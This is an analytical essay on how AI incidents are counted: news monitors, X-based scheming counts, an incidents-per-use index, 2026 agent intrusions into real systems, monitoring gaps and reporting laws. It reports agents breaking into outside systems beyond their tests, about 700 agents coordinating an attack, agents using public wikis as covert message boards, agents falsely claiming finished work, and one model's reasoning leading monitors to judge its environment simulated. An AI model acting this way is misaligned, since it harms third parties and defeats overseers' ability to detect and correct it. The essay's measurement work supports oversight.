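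The monitor has used this method only since November 2024. Before that it used older machine-learning techniques, and the OECD has been relabelling the earlier entries. Until it finishes, a trend that spans that date partly reflects the change in classifier. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit that returns to the news every few weeks could produce several entries.

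A single entry can also cover hundreds of cases, but every entry adds one to the total. In OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes more than 300 incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded in July 2026. Another entry describes one case, in which an AI assistant deleted a law professor's lecture notes and the professor later recovered them.

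The monitor's categories are also broad. It counts the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident, and its hazards include Norway's restrictions on new data centres and a German official's forecast of job losses over the next 15 years. Someone who wants to know whether AI systems are failing less often would first have to remove such entries.

The OECD's methodology page gives conflicting figures for the number of incidents and hazards the monitor takes in each day: around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. The monthly average for 2025 was 324, or about 11 a day, which fits the lower figure. An analyst who used 30 for one year and 10 for the next would wrongly conclude that the daily count had fallen by two thirds.

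### Why AI news is a poor denominator

The monitor's average rose from 92 entries a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Yet the OECD says on its website that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Both can be true if total AI news more than tripled.

News volume measures how much attention journalists pay to AI, which is only loosely related to how much people use it. In a hypothetical example, chatbot use doubles while the risk per conversation stays the same, so the monitor's entries rise from 300 to 600 a month. Meanwhile, coverage of data centres, elections and stock-market listings pushes AI news from 30,000 events a month to 90,000. The share of AI news about incidents falls from 1% to 0.67%, although harm has doubled. The share would rise again if journalists later wrote less about the stock market.

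A serious scandal can even lower the share. The original event adds one incident, but the hearings, new rules and company announcements that follow are also AI news, and the monitor classifies much of that follow-up as complementary information rather than further incidents. A scandal that led to 200 such events would add far more to the denominator than to the numerator.

Dividing by the amount of AI news partly corrects for growth in press coverage. If newspapers double their staff of technology reporters, they will probably find more incidents and also write more about everything else in AI, so the ratio will cancel some of that growth. It can't correct for growth in use, because news coverage of product launches and share prices doesn't rise in proportion to the number of conversations people have with AI systems.

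Shares can also mislead when analysts use them to compare kinds of harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others intermittent attention. A theme's share can shrink while its number of entries grows. For example, if vehicle incidents fell from 18% of the monitor's entries in 2022 to 8% in 2025, their number would still have risen from about 17 a month to 26. Neither change would measure crash rates, because driverless taxis covered many more miles by 2025.

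### Counting runaway agents on X

News reports miss most cases in which an AI agent ignores an instruction or deletes the wrong files, because few make a good story. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for such cases on the social network X, where users often post screenshots of what an agent did. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

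*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts incidents of scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers or users don't share. It also counts related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. The researchers' software collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420 posts that might be relevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. The researchers then merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

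The total depends heavily on the minimum score. A post scores 5 if it contains clear evidence and scheming or something related is more plausible than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the account raises some doubts. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. Requiring a 6 would have reduced the count by 74%, to 182, with no change in the posts or the agents.

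Changing the scoring model could have a similar effect. The researchers tested nine models on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is a good result, but so many incidents sit right at the threshold that a slightly stricter model could remove a large share of them.

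Merging duplicates becomes harder as incidents become more common. The software may merge two groups of posts from the same 60-day period if they involve the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, and their wording is similar enough. This works well when such events are rare. If dozens of people lose files to the same product in the same month, their complaints will look alike, and the software may merge reports of separate incidents. The count would then grow more slowly than the number of incidents.

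Even so, the Observatory finds far more incidents than appear in the news. It identified 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, while the AI Incident Database added seven entries in its category for agents and workflow failures from February through April.

### What the comparison with other posts controls for

The Observatory found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of its study as in the first. To check whether people were simply talking more about the subject, the researchers compared this increase with two broader sets of posts.

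| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts possibly about scheming | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Incidents per 1,000 posts possibly about scheming | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9 times |

If X had gained users, or if its users had become more interested in misbehaving AI, all of these numbers should have risen together. Incidents rose about 2.9 times as fast as posts that might be about scheming, so growth in general discussion explains only part of the increase.

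The comparison doesn't control for how much people used agents. Developers released several new agent systems during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework, in November. If the number of agent runs grew 2.9 times as fast as the number of posts about scheming, that growth would account for the rest of the increase even if each run was as safe as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how prone models are to scheme would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't, which their method can't provide. Users may also have become better at collecting evidence. A developer who once posted an angry complaint might now attach a full transcript, raising the post's score from 2 to 5.

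### A fall in June and a record in July

The Observatory has since recorded both a large fall and a large rise. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up 93.67% from June, which implies 158 in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 for July, almost double the June figure.

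July's 306 incidents were a monthly record. The 319 incidents from earlier in the year came from a 32-day window covering parts of February and March, so those months could each have had fewer than 306. Both periods averaged about ten incidents a day.

June had only about five incidents a day, 47% below the late-winter rate, and the count doubled in July. A reader who compared only June with late winter might have credited safer models for the fall. If the incidents were independent, differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. But agents could have behaved better in June and then worse in July, or people could have used them less, posted less about them, or posted more after a well-publicised case. The monthly totals don't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the Observatory kept its search terms and scoring the same throughout.

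The Observatory's dependence on volunteers makes later falls in its count just as hard to interpret. It counts an incident only if someone notices it, thinks it matters and posts about it on X. According to Eastern Eye, most of the people whose posts the Observatory used in 2026 were software developers describing problems at work. Developers could move to another social network, or their employers could forbid them to share screenshots. They might also get used to agents that claim to have finished work they never did, and stop posting about it. More worryingly, if an agent became better at concealing what it had done, its users would post fewer screenshots because they wouldn't know there was anything to report.

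Comparing a fall in incidents with the change in the number of posts about scheming would help distinguish some of these possibilities. If both halved, people probably left X or lost interest. If incidents halved while the discussion continued, the cause could be safer agents, better concealment or a stricter scoring model. Distinguishing these would require records from the agents' developers, including the number of runs and a random sample of what happened in them.

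### An index of incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues made the most direct attempt to divide public incident counts by usage. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, covering chatbots and other systems built on the most advanced models. Since no one publishes such a figure, they built one index of incidents and another of usage. Each index averages several data series and runs from 2023, when it is set to 1, to 2025.

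| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's moderation actions, notices from users and reports to NCMEC | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Accounts banned by Anthropic and its reports to NCMEC | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative AI | Tokens (pieces of text or other data) that models process |
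| | Companies' spending on access to AI models, counted twice |

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.77-fold and the usage index rose 19.26-fold. Dividing the first by the second gives 19.6%, so by this measure, incidents per unit of use fell to about a fifth of their 2023 level. The researchers say this suggests that the most advanced AI systems are becoming more reliable.

They tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations, which is good evidence that no single series is responsible for the fall. But this test can't reveal a weakness that several series share, and the two most independent measures of harm, database entries and lawsuits, both depend on people with limited time.

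The AI Incident Database had 149 incidents for 2023 in the AI Index's later count. If recorded incidents had kept pace with a 19-fold increase in use, there would have been nearly 2,900 in 2025, or 55 a week. The database's editors add about eight a week. Even if only half of the 2023 cases involved generative AI, the editors would have needed to add more than three times as many entries as they do to keep pace. A constant rate of harm per use would therefore look like a steep decline. Courts and lawyers have more capacity than a small group of editors, but it would still be surprising if lawsuits grew 19-fold in two years just because people sent more messages.

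Reporting delay is a much smaller problem here. If late reports raised the 2025 database count by a fifth, the count would more than double over the two years instead of roughly doubling, but usage would still have grown far faster.

### How the choice of series changes the result

Trout and colleagues also compare individual pairs of series, and the results differ widely. The last column below gives each change as an annual rate, assuming a steady pace.

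| Incidents | Usage | Period | Ratio at the end | Equivalent after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | Usage index | 2023 to 2025 | 19.6% | 44% |
| AI Incident Database cases | Companies' AI spending | 2023 to 2025 | 8.7% | 29% |
| Lawsuits | Companies' AI spending | 2023 to 2025 | 12.1% | 35% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | Daily ChatGPT messages | 2024 to 2025 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

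Dividing incidents by companies' spending on AI models, which grew 25-fold, produces the steepest fall. But many cases in the database have nothing to do with companies that buy access to these models. When a scammer puts a fake video of a doctor on Facebook, the victim may never have used an AI system, so corporate spending is a poor measure of people's exposure to such scams.

OpenAI's incident and usage figures match best, because the same company supplied both. Its moderation figures grew 5.1-fold in a year and its message count grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth. That fall is hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have become better or worse at finding violations. The moderation figures also include notices sent under a European law, while the messages come from users everywhere, so growth outside Europe could lower the ratio by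 itself.

Token counts can grow without any more opportunity for harm, just as the invented hospital's sepsis calculations can. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can use many times as many tokens as other models on the same question. Trout and colleagues add that Google runs AI on every search query, which inflates the token count further.

Only one of the 45 combinations rises. It leaves out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so it includes only the AI companies' own figures. Its incident index for 2025 is 145.8 times the starting value, and dividing that by the full usage index gives a ratio more than seven times as high as in 2023. The researchers attribute most of this rise to missing data, and they are probably right. Anthropic reported nothing to NCMEC in 2023, and neither company has figures for some of the other series that year,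 so the starting value is near zero and almost any later number is enormous by comparison.

The missing data may also affect the main result. Removing one series from an average of four can raise the average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03. If one series had no starting value and the average used only three, the limit would be 5.66. Removing the AI Incident Database raised the index to 5.94. Similarly, removing ChatGPT's weekly users raised the usage index from 19.26 to 33.58, when a simple average could reach only about 24. The published figures therefore can't be simple averages of complete series, and the exact value of 19.6% must depend on how the researchers handled the gaps. The direction of the result is more certain, because cases in the database roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled while every long-running measure of use grew much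 faster.

### Why bans and lawsuits don't belong in one numerator

The incident index averages harms that happened with harms a company may have prevented. When Anthropic bans an account, it may stop someone before they hurt anybody. The index in the invented example below gives equal weight to banned accounts and to harms that reach people.

| | Starting year | Company looks harder | Company looks less |
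|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| Harms that reach people | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Incident index | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.90 |

When the company looks harder for abuse, harm halves but the index rises by 75%. When it cuts back its search, harm rises by half and the index falls by 10%. Trout and colleagues argue that including prevented harms makes their conclusion more cautious, because it inflates the number of incidents. That is reasonable for years in which companies expanded enforcement, but it would not hold for a year in which a company cut it, as Meta did in January 2025.

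Lawsuits raise a different problem because some do not arise from people using AI. The researchers began with 415 cases from a George Washington University database, removed four duplicates, and kept 173 that involved generative AI or similar systems and began between 2023 and 2025. Their filter deliberately included copyright disputes over the material that companies use to train models. A newspaper that sues over its articles is objecting to training that took place before anyone used the model, so there is no reason to expect such suits to increase with the number of messages. A wrongful-death suit over a chatbot's advice does arise from use, but a family may take years to file it. Lawsuits also depend on lawyers finding a legal theory that might win, and a single ruling could encourage or discourage hundreds of them.

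A single action by OpenAI could have dominated the index. When OpenAI dropped a feature in 2024 that had made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable, it removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. The researchers excluded them, which seems right, since the company was withdrawing a feature rather than responding to thousands of separate harms. Including them would have made the 2024 figure at least five times as large, and growth in 2025 would have looked much smaller or even negative.

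Counting each kind of event separately and dividing by the amount of use that could have caused it would be more informative. Suicides that families link to chatbots could be divided by the number of long personal conversations, and database deletions by the number of agent runs that had permission to delete. Banned accounts would be better treated as a measure of enforcement and reported with a random sample of conversations, to estimate how much abuse the company missed.

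### How much weight the index can bear

Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance start-up that produced the index. The company stands to benefit if insurers and their customers come to see AI as an insurable risk. The report's many co-authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the report states that they don't necessarily endorse all of its claims. The company's commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and some of the report's claims would worry an insurer, such as the claim that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe.

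The researchers say that the index has weak validity as a measure of incidents and that three yearly data points can't establish a statistically significant trend. They suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing as failures become routine and attract less coverage. Companies also have reputations to protect, so nobody knows how often AI fails inside businesses, the use that matters most to an insurer.

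The claim that use has grown faster than recorded incidents is well supported. Whether AI has become safer per use depends on how much the share of incidents that get recorded has changed. If that share in 2025 was only a fifth of what it was in 2023, the true rate of incidents per use would not have fallen at all. Some improvement is still likely, because OpenAI and Anthropic have reported fewer unsafe answers in tests of newer models. Those tests are better evidence of improvement than the index is.

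Even a real fall of this size would not necessarily mean less harm. Recorded incidents still nearly quadrupled, and the index gives a chatbot that invents a refund policy the same weight as one that a family blames for a death. If incidents per use fell to 19.6% of their earlier level while the average incident became ten times as harmful, the expected harm per use would almost double.

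## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, and what reporting laws would capture

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human help. In 2026, agents made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google entered computer systems without authorisation during tests, training or internal research. Nobody publishes a measure of how much agents are used, as Waymo does with its mileage. But the dates of these incidents are fairly well documented, so we can work out what a public count would have been on a given day.

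### What was public at the end of June

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | 9 September |
| Three Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Gemini model enters the systems of three companies | May | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 24 September |
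| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | July | July | 16 July, linked to OpenAI on 21 July |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the incidents that began in April. Anthropic later described the January incident in a post that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. The Medicare dates come from a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails and texts. The dates for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, come from *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The weakest date, for Gemini, comes from a brief mention in a Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

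A dashboard that counted these cases as they became public would have shown zero on 30 June, although at least four had already happened: one in January, at least one in April, one in May and one in June. By the end of September, it would have shown all four for the first half of the year. Much of the jump in publicly known cases from June to July came from companies starting to read their old records, but anyone comparing the two months as the news came out would have seen misbehaviour appear suddenly.

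The order of events also changed. bzh.life described the Gemini case as the first known one in which an AI left a controlled test and entered real systems, but Anthropic's January incident came about four months earlier. According to IST, OpenAI said that its agents had collaborated on planning the Hugging Face attack in early May. Dating the incident from then would move it from the third quarter to the second.

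The public learned of the Medicare incident 97 days after it happened. The agent entered the portal, which publishes statistics on the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June (Australian time). OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, 54 days later. After another 29 days, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email, and the public found out five days later.

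Delays of this length are common. By 30 October, Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, had listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and the company's disclosure. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that median, a dashboard drawn up on the last day of a quarter will include about 34% of the quarter's incidents. The true median is probably longer, because Manifold can't list incidents that companies haven't disclosed. An incident from mid-August that takes 200 days to become public won't appear in such a list until the following March.

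### What prompted companies to search

Hugging Face detected the agents in its own systems, and its discovery led to most of the other discoveries. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, and it found three incidents the next day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to search its earlier training and evaluation activity, and it found the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public count for the first half of the year might have stayed at zero for much longer.

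Most of the other organisations noticed nothing. Anthropic had made contact with two of its three affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had detected the activity. Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The same thing happened in India, where the computer emergency response team, Cert-In, said on 15 October that AI developers had voluntarily disclosed several cases of their models reaching Indian organisations' live systems. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of the organisations had detected the access. A public count of such incidents therefore depends heavily on whether developers choose to look for them and report them. Cert-In didn't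 name the organisations or the developers, so outsiders can't tell whether other counts already include some of these cases.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a further incident, which AISI found during its own testing. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Staff stopped the tests within an hour and found that some agents had spent up to three days taking actions against real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

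| Search | What prompted it | Records searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | OpenAI's disclosure | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| Anthropic, August and September | Preparing transcripts for an outside review | About 481 million transcripts | Four incidents, in seven runs |
| OpenAI, by mid-August | The Hugging Face incident | "Billions" of runs | The Medicare incident, among others |
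| AISI, from 28 July | A security alert | 122 test runs | 19 actions, in ten runs |

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

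The wider search also shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000. Seven out of 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower, even though Anthropic had found an additional incident. The smaller total is the better denominator because it covers cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no such opportunity, since a first scan for signs of internet access selected only 9.2 million (1.9%) for closer review.

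Anthropic had logged all seven runs, but nobody had noticed what they contained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The post doesn't give the sample size. If it was 10%, the review had a 10% chance of including any given run and a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven. In the five-factor formula, the problem was low detection sensitivity rather than low logging coverage.

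In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called it troubling that the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

### Incidents, runs, agents and actions

The incidents look very different depending on what one counts.

| | Incidents | Runs or agents | Other counts |
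|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 7 runs | 15 outside systems ran one harmful package |
| Medicare | 1 | 1 agent | Four government systems reached |
| AISI | 1 | 10 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions |
| Hugging Face | 1 | About 700 agents | About 17,600 actions, over 70,000 messages and files |

The action count for Hugging Face comes from the company's forensic timeline, which IST summarises. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

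The Hugging Face attack is one of seven incidents, but it accounts for more than 97% of the agents or runs involved, so a chart of agents would show little else. If three unrelated agents each broke into a company the following month, the number of incidents would triple while the number of agents fell from 700 to three. The number of messages is an even less useful measure of harm, because an agent can send thousands of them without affecting anyone outside the test.

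The number of incidents best represents how many separate failures occurred, and the number of agents or organisations roughly indicates their scale. A developer that switches from counting agents or organisations to counting incidents between reports could report a fall of over 99% without any change in its agents.

### Why AISI's 8% does not apply to ordinary use

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs, or 8%. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Almost none of the test's conditions would apply to a routine commercial task such as tidying a spreadsheet. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended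 scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid contacting real people.

The 8% rate doesn't even carry over to other cybersecurity tests. At that rate, about 11,600 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed would have been affected, but Anthropic found six. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since AISI counted unsuccessful attempts while Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems. Test conditions and models also differed.

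To compare the models with each other, an analyst needs the number of runs for each.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of runs | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |

The share of runs with an unsanctioned action was about seven times as large for Anthropic's Mythos 5 as for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's single sustained line of activity. The evidence for a difference between the models is therefore weaker than it would be from the same number of independent runs.

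The clean records of the other five models are also weak evidence. Those models averaged about nine runs each, and a model with Mythos 5's 21% rate would have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many runs each model had on each of AISI's two simulated networks, and how many of those runs used the misconfigured prompt.

Secondary reports can add errors. IST gives a total of 17 actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5, whereas AISI gives a total of 19, with 17 by Mythos 5. A dashboard that used AISI's total first and IST's later would show a fall of about 11%, even though both totals describe the same event.

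### What developers publish about monitoring and use

Since the July incidents, Anthropic has added to its tests a classifier that blocks escape attempts in real time and alerts a person. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and a rise in coverage from 55% to 95% would by itself increase the recorded count by 73%.

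Anthropic has also tested its monitors on the transcripts of the incidents. Its new real-time monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on its commercial coding agent would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A set of after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Publishing these results is good practice, but three incidents are too few to establish a detection rate. With two of three blocked, the 95% confidence interval for the filters' block rate is 9% to 99%. The test also covers only incidents that Anthropic found, and those it hasn't found may be harder to detect.

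There is even less public information about how much people use agents. AISI has studied 177,000 agent tools, which let a model take steps such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) draws on that work and reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools by early 2026, that half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions.

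Downloads indicate exposure better than the volume of AI news does, but they are a poor substitute for a count of runs. One person might download a tool and never open it, while a company might use another copy for thousands of tasks a day. The number of tools can also grow because developers publish many versions of the same tool. A tool study is more useful for describing what agents can do. If more agents can send email or delete files, each run offers more opportunity for harm, and a count of runs would not show that change.

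User numbers have the same limitation. Meta's Muse agent system, released in September, quickly passed four million users, according to Matias and Zhang. This probably added a great deal of exposure in a few weeks, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many tasks those users gave their agents or what permissions the agents had.

Agent developers could give outsiders a much better denominator by publishing the number of runs each month, broken down by whether the agent had internet access and whether it could change anything outside its own workspace. They would also need to state the share of runs in each group that a monitor reviewed.

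### How pauses reduced the number of opportunities

From July to September, AI companies cut back on the activities that had produced many of these incidents. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. AISI ended the related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late September it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

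By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cybersecurity tests and most of its reinforcement learning, though some high-risk environments remained paused.

Suppose a company carries out 100,000 risky test runs a month and averages four incidents per 100,000 runs. If it pauses testing for three weeks out of four, the expected number of incidents that month falls from four to one, and it has a 37% chance of having none. Its agents are no safer, and the expected number will return to four when testing resumes at the old pace.

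Dividing by total activity wouldn't correct for such a pause, because companies pause the riskiest work and keep the rest running. The 141,006 cybersecurity runs that Anthropic first reviewed are equivalent to 0.03% of the 481 million transcripts in its later search. If Anthropic had stopped those runs, total activity would have barely changed, but incidents per transcript could have fallen to zero.

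Once testing resumes, it will take a long record without incidents to show that the new controls work. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs. By the rule of three, it would need about 141,000 comparable, effectively monitored runs without an incident to say with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below that level. The count will also depend on whether blocked attempts are treated as incidents, because the real-time classifier ends a run as soon as it detects an attempt to leave the test environment. Reporting blocked and successful attempts separately would show whether the agents' behaviour had changed or only the controls.

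A controlled comparison can provide faster evidence because it holds exposure constant. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. This is better evidence of improvement than a month with few incidents during a pause. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

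The public count may not fall during a pause either. Cert-In's advisory came in October, after the pauses had begun, because the timing of disclosures depends on the pace of investigations, not on how much testing is under way. A count organised by disclosure date could rise while agents are doing less, then fall months later when they are doing more.

### What the reporting laws require

A legal duty to report could make counts less dependent on what companies choose to disclose. The main laws set high thresholds, however.

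| Law | Event to report | Recipient | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incident | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Now |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | From 2 December 2027 for many uses |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Since 1 January 2026 |
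| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | A new state office | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) describes two sets of duties that use this definition. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models report to the AI Office, under rules spelled out in a voluntary code of practice. Makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will report to national authorities. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to tell the maker first and then the authorities.

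SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more narrowly. The definition covers death or injury from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's amended definition largely follows California's.

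Outsiders will see little of what companies report. EU reports go to authorities, not to the public. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, and New York's office will also report annually. None of the incident reports has to state how many times agents ran or what share of those runs the company monitored. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but a regulator can't tell from this what share of the logs anyone checks.

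### Applying the definitions to two incidents

The Medicare incident would probably not be reportable under any of these laws. European law would probably not require a report even if the incident had happened to a European agency, because nobody died, the portal kept working and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. The agent read internal files and created a small test file, which is hard to describe as serious harm to property. California's law would probably not require a report either, because the incident caused no injury or catastrophic damage and no published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI.

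Even if a 15-day deadline had applied, it would have saved little time. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due by about 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian government. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because it runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore report an incident long after it happens and still comply with the law.

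The Hugging Face incident is more likely to be reportable in Europe. Hennis thinks it fits the Act's framework, and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. For the incident to meet the definition of a serious incident, a regulator would probably have to consider the intrusion serious harm to property. In California, it could plausibly qualify only under the provision on deception. OpenAI's agents left a test environment without permission, but a regulator would also have to find that they had deceived OpenAI and that this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about both points.

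A state summary could therefore report zero critical safety incidents for 2026, even though about 700 agents attacked another company that year. The count would be accurate under the law's definition but a poor guide to how well developers control their agents.

Hennis also applies the EU definition to a milder case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents wrote to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after officials had reportedly known for weeks, and said that its practices for disclosing misaligned behaviour needed to expand. Hennis concludes that the law would not have required a report. A regulator that wanted early warning of the Hugging Face attack would have wanted reports of cases like this one, even though it was not a disaster.

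Other gaps come from the rules on who has to report. Both state laws use training compute to determine which models they cover, and Matias and Zhang argue that this cannot account for agents, whose risk also depends on their autonomy, tools and setting. If someone downloads an open model and runs an agent on their own computer, the model's developer can't observe what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. Several governments may change their rules soon. Australia, for example, plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the government's case for it.

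### Tests of escalation rules and company filings

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* examines why reporting rules miss incidents. It proposes a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs to go to a higher authority, and applies it to ten real and constructed cases involving cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, psychological harm and multiple agents. It finds that the criteria depend on three layers: definitions, available data and the rule that triggers a report. A gap in one layer affects those after it. For instance, if a definition excludes unauthorised access that causes no damage, nobody collects data on it, and even a well-designed trigger will not produce a report.

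The researchers identify patterns that cause frameworks including the EU AI Act and SB 53 to miss incidents. One is assessing incidents individually, which misses harm that builds up across incidents. Suppose a company's agents each read a few files without permission on 1,000 different websites. No single case would be a serious incident, but together they would show that the company had a control problem. Rules designed for single events are also poorly suited to continuing conditions, such as the psychological effects of talking to chatbots.

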